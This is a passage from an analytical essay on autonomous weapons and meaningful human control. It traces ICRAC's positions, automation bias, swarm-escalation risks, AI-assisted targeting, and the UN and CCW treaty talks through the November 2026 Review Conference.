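| 2 | Software marks several vehicles as possible launchers, and the operator chooses which to attack, if any | Acceptable if the operator has time and attention to deliberate |
| 3 | Software selects one vehicle, and the operator must approve the attack | Unacceptable |
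| 4 | Software selects a vehicle and will fire unless the operator stops it within a few seconds | Unacceptable |
| 5 | Software selects a vehicle and fires with nobody involved | Unacceptable |

In early 2014 Sharkey still thought level 3 might be acceptable, given enough time. He later rejected it because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer and stop looking for evidence against it. His main example is an experiment by Mary Cummings on an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendations were wrong, operators who only had to approve them became significantly less accurate.

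Sharkey explains this with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic reasoning and slow deliberation. Automatic reasoning fills gaps with a coherent story. An observer may mistake people loading muckrakes onto a truck for fighters loading rifles, or assume that a man with a gun is an enemy without looking for another explanation, such as a wolf threatening his goats. A short time limit makes deliberation almost impossible. Sharkey blames the short time allowed for a veto for two errors in the Iraq war, when American Patriot batteries fired on friendly aircraft. They destroyed an American F/A-18 and a British Tornado, and three airmen died.

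The guidelines end with five conditions. At the time of a specific attack, a commander or operator should have full awareness of the target area and be able to notice and react to any changes since the attack was planned. The person should also take an active mental part in the attack, have time to think about the target and the likely harm, and be able to call the attack off quickly.

Opponents raised two objections. One was that human control never disappears. The Red Cross's *Autonomous control is human control* (2018) argues that a person who activates an autonomous weapon knowing that it may attack has made the decision to attack, and the machine only carries out a process. The American delegation had said much the same in 2014. This is correct, but it leaves out how much the person knows. An officer who sends the drone out at noon for six hours has decided that it may destroy launchers,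 but not that it should fire at one particular truck at dusk with a family walking past. Sharkey's conditions address that difference.

In 2014 Matthew Waxman made the other objection, that a requirement for meaningful human control could cast doubt on many weapons already in service. The objection succeeds against Sharkey's version of the requirement, because an artillery crew cannot call back a shell and some missile defences leave a supervisor only seconds to intervene.

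Amoroso and Tamburrini try to meet this objection by giving up on a single standard. They argue that control should stop a malfunction from harming civilians, keep someone accountable, and ensure that a moral agent decides about people's lives. They find the Dutch government's approach, which locates control in the planning of an attack, too permissive for weapons that search for targets after launch, but they think a uniform rule for every weapon would be too strict. They propose Levels 1 and 2 as the default, with exceptions that states could agree on according to what a weapon does, where it operates and how it works.

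Under their proposal, the circling drone would stay at level 1 or 2 because it searches for targets of opportunity. If planners had mapped fixed launchers beforehand, level 3 might be enough, because people would already have chosen the targets. Level 4 could be acceptable for systems that protect occupied sites or vehicles from incoming fire, such as the American Phalanx, Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS. The proposal rules out level 5.

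This is the most workable version of ICRAC's position, but automation bias still threatens it. At level 3 the operator only has to confirm that nothing important has changed, and that check is as vulnerable to the bias as any other approval. Amoroso and Tamburrini want to counter the bias through training and by designing weapons that give operators information and reasons they can understand. They admitted in 2019 that deep neural networks mostly could not do this, so their standard would have excluded many of the systems that armies most wanted. *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021), a later version of the argument, bases the default on uncertainty about how autonomous weapons behave. If the weapons became more predictable, governments would have grounds to ask for more exceptions.

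### Two swarms at close range

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) addresses the risk of unintended war. The technology was no longer hypothetical, since the Pentagon had demonstrated a swarm of 103 small drones in October 2016.

Two hostile states in a severe crisis might each have a swarm of armed drones patrolling near the other's. Whichever swarm fired first might destroy its opponent, so a delay of a few seconds could mean losing every drone. An officer would be too slow to respond, so both sides would program their swarms to react to signs of attack in a fraction of a second. If one swarm's sensors then misidentified a glint of sunlight as the flame of a rocket, it would fire, the other swarm would fire back, and the fighting would begin before anyone on either side had read the alert.

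The two states cannot test this encounter in advance, because neither will show the other its software. Altmann and Sauer compare the problem to interactions between commercial algorithms. In 2011 the pricing programs of two Amazon sellers drove an out-of-print biology textbook up to $23.7 million. High-speed trading programs played an essential part in the "flash crash" on the New York Stock Exchange in May 2010, until automatic circuit breakers suspended trading, a safeguard that has no equivalent between two armies.

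During the Cold War, early-warning systems repeatedly gave false warnings of nuclear attack, once because of sunlight reflected off clouds and once because someone had loaded a training tape. Officers had ten to thirty minutes before the missiles would have arrived, and used that time to check whether the warnings were real.

The opposing view is that automation could make a crisis less likely to escalate. Drones do not panic, and losing them kills nobody, so a government could order its swarm to absorb the first shot and wait before firing back, which it could hardly ask of a ship's crew. People with seconds to decide are not reliably cautious either, as the Patriot shootdowns showed. Altmann and Sauer themselves report the argument that machines without an instinct for self-preservation could delay returning fire.

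But a swarm waits only if its owner has programmed it to, and the first attack may destroy a swarm that waits. Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, said in 2016 that the United States would not give machines the authority to make lethal decisions. He said it would delegate authority only for tasks too fast for human reactions, such as cyber or electronic warfare, but might have to reconsider if a competitor delegated more. Programming a swarm to wait is easy, but doing so alone is risky, so the steadying effect depends on each side believing that the other has done it too.

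That is a good argument for an agreement, though not necessarily for a complete ban. States could keep their swarms apart, or forbid them to attack nuclear forces. Altmann and Sauer consider such limits and doubt that any capable state would accept the loss of military power. The ban they prefer would mean an even greater loss for those states. They also concede that the spiral requires two swarms, so it would not arise against an enemy without autonomous weapons.

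## The push for a treaty, 2019 to November 2026

In November 2019 the parties to the CCW endorsed eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. The principles affirm that international humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons, and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them because accountability cannot pass to a machine. They create no new duties and do not specify how much control a person must have over an attack. At the treaty's Review Conference in December 2021, many governments wanted to start negotiating binding rules. Russia, the United States and a few others did not, and because the conference decides by consensus, it could agree only that the experts should go on meeting.

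The proposals differed widely by then. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists a binding treaty, a non-binding document, a clarification of existing duties, and the view that states need no further legal measures.

### Is existing law enough?

Governments that hold this last view point out that humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks with any weapon. An additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to review the legality of each new weapon, and the United States, which never ratified the protocol, conducts reviews under its own policy. On this view, a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians is already unlawful wherever civilians are present, and there is no need to ban one that can. American delegates also argued in 2018 that automation can protect civilians, for example in munitions that destroy themselves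 when they fail to find their target. A treaty written too early might rule out such features.

ICRAC argued in a May 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, that the risks to peace were so grave that codes of conduct and political declarations would not be enough. It also repeated Asaro's demand that a person weigh the life to be taken, and said that being able to blame someone afterwards was no substitute. A year later it added that without binding limits, nothing would stop armies from using fast, large-scale systems indiscriminately, whether on purpose or because people had left the judgement to a machine.

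The "on purpose" part of that answer is weak, since a government willing to break the present law might break a treaty too. The rest is stronger, because humanitarian law does not specify how closely a person must examine each target. One army could have an officer check every attack while another left a weapon running for a week, and both could claim to comply. States also review their own weapons and seldom publish the results, and humanitarian law does little to reduce the danger of an accidental war between swarms.

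### ICRAC's two-tier treaty

The committee's demand had changed considerably by its 2024 submission, which endorsed the Red Cross's two-tier approach of prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. ICRAC wanted to prohibit systems whose operation or effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, systems that people cannot use with meaningful human control, and systems designed to target human beings. A treaty would limit how long, where and on what scale all other systems may operate, and would allow them to attack only objects that are military by nature.

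ICRAC's treaty could allow an army to send an autonomous drone over a stretch of road for an hour to look for tanks, if the drone is predictable and its operators can follow events and call it off. The treaty would not allow the same drone to search for enemy fighters on foot. It also would not let the drone decide to destroy a bridge that carries both army lorries and school buses, because a person would have to weigh the bridge's military value against its value to civilians.

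Under the Berlin Statement of 2010, the drone could normally have attacked the tanks only if a human had decided on each attack. ICRAC had also stopped asking for caps on the range and number of remotely operated weapons. But the new demand was broader in other ways, covering software that generates or selects targets and the automated use of force by police and border guards. ICRAC did not specify in the submission how much understanding of a system is "sufficient". Depending on how strictly the word is interpreted, the demand could exclude most weapons that rely on neural networks or very few of them.

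Because of this scope, ICRAC preferred the UN General Assembly to a new CCW protocol. The CCW deals with conventional weapons in armed conflict. ICRAC feared that a protocol would neglect the right to life, the prohibition of torture and the right to dignity, which also bind police forces in peacetime. It also feared that a protocol would leave out the automated targeting and release of nuclear weapons. The Assembly includes every UN member and can decide by majority. Moving the talks there would remove Russia's veto, but Russia could still stay outside the treaty, as it could if the CCW adopted majority voting.

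The UN General Assembly's First Committee, where all member states vote on disarmament before the full Assembly does, passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 by 164 votes to 5. The committee asked the Secretary-General to collect views, and ICRAC contributed. In 2024 it voted 161 to 3 for a resolution that led to consultations in New York the following May. It passed another resolution in 2025 by 156 votes to 5. In October 2026, 163 states voted in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

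Fewer states supported a treaty than voted for these resolutions. The United States voted in favour in 2023 and 2024 while opposing binding rules in Geneva, then voted against in 2025. None of the resolutions opened negotiations.

ICRAC used the New York consultations to raise a subject that the experts in Geneva had not discussed. Matthew Breay Bolton, a political scientist at Pace University and a member of the committee, asked who would clean up the pollution if an autonomous weapon sank a ship, and who would pay to care for civilians the weapon disabled. For almost three decades, treaties on other weapons have included duties to help victims and clear contaminated land. Bolton warned against copying these provisions unchanged because they might duplicate or weaken duties that states already have under human rights law.

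### Software that nominates targets

In April 2025 ICRAC sent the Secretary-General a second submission, on AI-enabled targeting, in which software analyses surveillance data and proposes people or buildings to attack, and a person approves or rejects each proposal. Such a system is not an autonomous weapon, because the software does not carry out the attack. ICRAC had been involved with the subject since 2018, when Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Asaro and Suchman helped write an open letter from academics supporting the employees, and Google let the contract lapse.

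The submission raises five concerns. The first is that the software learns from vaguely defined categories such as "operative" or "affiliate", so it may nominate civilians as targets while appearing precise, and outsiders cannot check why it chose them. The second is surveillance. ICRAC cites Human Rights Watch research on Gaza indicating that the Israeli military's tools depend on systematic monitoring of all Palestinian residents, with some of the data collected before the current hostilities. ICRAC considers this surveillance incompatible with human rights law.

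Third, armies treat people as threats because of statistical associations instead of what they are visibly doing. A man might resemble a fighter in the data because he shares a phone with his brother or often visits the same building. Fourth, patterns in old data may not hold once a war has changed how people live. A family that flees its home and changes phones may suddenly look suspicious. The fifth concern is that the software produces targets faster than people can examine them, which increases the harm to civilians and leaves fewer opportunities to end a conflict by other means.

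Militaries argue that an army that finds and strikes targets sooner gains a "decision advantage", and that analysts cannot read all the data modern sensors collect. The Israeli military said in 2024 that its systems only help analysts, who must independently verify that each target is lawful. But that April, the Israeli magazine +972 cited intelligence officers who said they had often spent about 20 seconds on a person whom a program called Lavender had marked as a militant.

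ICRAC calls the argument from speed circular, because each side needs to be faster only because the other is speeding up. This is partly unfair, since an army under fire from a mobile rocket launcher has good reason to find it quickly, whatever software the enemy owns. The concern about human checks is harder to answer. An officer who spends an hour on each name can review about eight in a working day. Spending 20 seconds on each allows 180 approvals in an hour, but if commanders want that rate, the officer's approval adds very little.

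That objection is to how armies use the tools, though, and armies could take more time. Sharkey's 2018 guidelines accepted software that offers a person several possible targets, provided the person has time to deliberate. In 2025 ICRAC went further and said that armies must not use AI in targeting at all, insofar as it is shown to break international law. The surveillance of a whole population is a better reason for such a ban, because it would continue even if officers were more careful.

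### What is confirmed about use in combat

Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, describes a growing deployment of autonomous weapons, particularly drones, in Ukraine, Lebanon, Iran and elsewhere. But when the UN and the Red Cross renewed a joint appeal for bans and restrictions on 25 August 2026, neither had confirmed the use of such weapons on the battlefield, according to ICTJ's *UN and Red Cross Step Up Call for International Rules* (2026). Activists believe that drones able to strike independently have been used in a few places but not widely, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

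Part of the disagreement is over what counts as an autonomous weapon. In March 2026 Reuters described the AI-assisted weapons used in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza as semi-autonomous. On some drones in Ukraine, for instance, an operator picks the target and software steers the last stretch in case jamming cuts the radio link. These drones are not autonomous weapons in the usual sense, because a human chooses the target.

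The best-known claim of fully autonomous use concerns Libya. A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had pursued retreating forces there in 2020 and had been programmed to attack without a data link. The panel did not establish that any of the drones had chosen a target by itself. Wreckage seldom shows whether a drone did so, because the same drone may be able to operate with or without human control.

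### The rolling text

In 2023 the CCW parties asked the Group of Governmental Experts to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) describes how the group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, drafted a rolling text and revised it from session to session.

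The central phrase of the draft was "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The version ICRAC quoted in May 2025 said states should ensure this by, among other things, having a human assess the legal obligations and ethical considerations, especially the effects of selecting and attacking targets. Asaro welcomed this passage. But "context-appropriate" could sensibly allow less human involvement for a missile defence than for a drone over a city, as Amoroso and Tamburrini had proposed for ICRAC, or it could let an army argue that every fast-moving battle calls for less control.

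In September 2025, delegates were still debating what the phrase meant, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). At the same session, Brazil said on behalf of 42 states that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the text. The CCW's annual meeting that November could have taken up the offer, but the organisers had cut it from three days to one and limited it to administrative and procedural decisions (Varella, *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties*, 2025).

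The chair presented a new version to observers on 28 January 2026. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that the chair had moved human judgement and control from the section on existing law to the one on duties specific to autonomous weapons. This implied that such control went beyond what the law already required.

Most observers thought the text a good basis for negotiations, but they found gaps:

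- The draft treated legal reviews, testing and training as recommendations instead of duties.
- It would let states develop and acquire prohibited weapons for training and countermeasures. The chair had taken this exception from the treaty on cluster munitions, without that treaty's reporting duties.
- It said that a system should not "significantly" change the parameters of its mission without a human, which left room for smaller changes.
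- Language on predictability that delegates had agreed earlier was missing.

The draft also lacked a ban on systems that target people, one of ICRAC's three prohibitions. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) asked for that ban and complained that the draft's prohibitions largely repeated humanitarian law. If so, the governments that thought existing law sufficient had already won much of the argument over the first tier.

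The experts met again in March and from late August. By then, over 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the text, including 66 parties to the CCW, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). Those 66 are just over half of the treaty's members, enough to win a vote but not to produce a consensus.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript of in den Bosch's later remarks to a preparatory meeting. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called the agreed definition of these weapons a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report understated the group's progress but gave states enough to start negotiating.

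Türkiye accepted the report on a very different understanding. According to another United Nations transcript, its delegate insisted that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument, and that the text does not require constant direct human control of a weapon. The delegate also rejected any duty to share source code or training data, which inspectors might need to check what a weapon can do.

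### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Guterres had set the end of that year as the deadline for a binding agreement, and in a video message he urged the delegates to move towards negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed to begin negotiations.

About 100 countries favoured binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the organisers to cancel some formal meetings. On the last night, delegates argued over a handful of words until after 4 a.m. on Saturday. The conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, said in AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that some countries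 had objected to the word "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate".

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how the wording changed. Løvold, who works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors. The agencies' reports confirm the final change of verb but not each step before it.

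| Time | Wording under discussion, according to Løvold |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028; a dozen states would have accepted a one-year deadline |
| Thursday evening | Square brackets, which mark disputed text, around all the operative parts; "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
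| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", with its legal force left open |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions and restrictions |

On this account, supporters of a treaty had given up on making it binding before Russia secured the change of verb. This was a larger concession than the verb, because states could negotiate for years over a document that would not bind them.

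The mandate commits the parties to work by consensus on an international instrument over the next two years. This goes a little further than the 2023 mandate, which required the experts to produce only elements of one. Thöni expects the talks to settle which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states may use under regulation, so the two-tier approach remains part of the plan of work. But no state has to change a weapon or stop developing one before 2028, when any party can block the instrument's adoption. The parties have also not promised that the instrument will be binding or that it will prohibit anything.

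ICRAC published little during these months. In August 2026 the newest statement on its website was still Asaro's from May 2025. Acheson's report of the January consultation mentions civil society groups but does not name the speakers. In November Elke Schwarz, one of ICRAC's vice-chairs, called the outcome a "damp squib" and thought it put the viability of the present forum in doubt. Løvold quotes her as a professor at Queen Mary University of London and does not mention ICRAC. Reuters reported that some observers and former military officials thought states should be ready to consider a process outside that forum.
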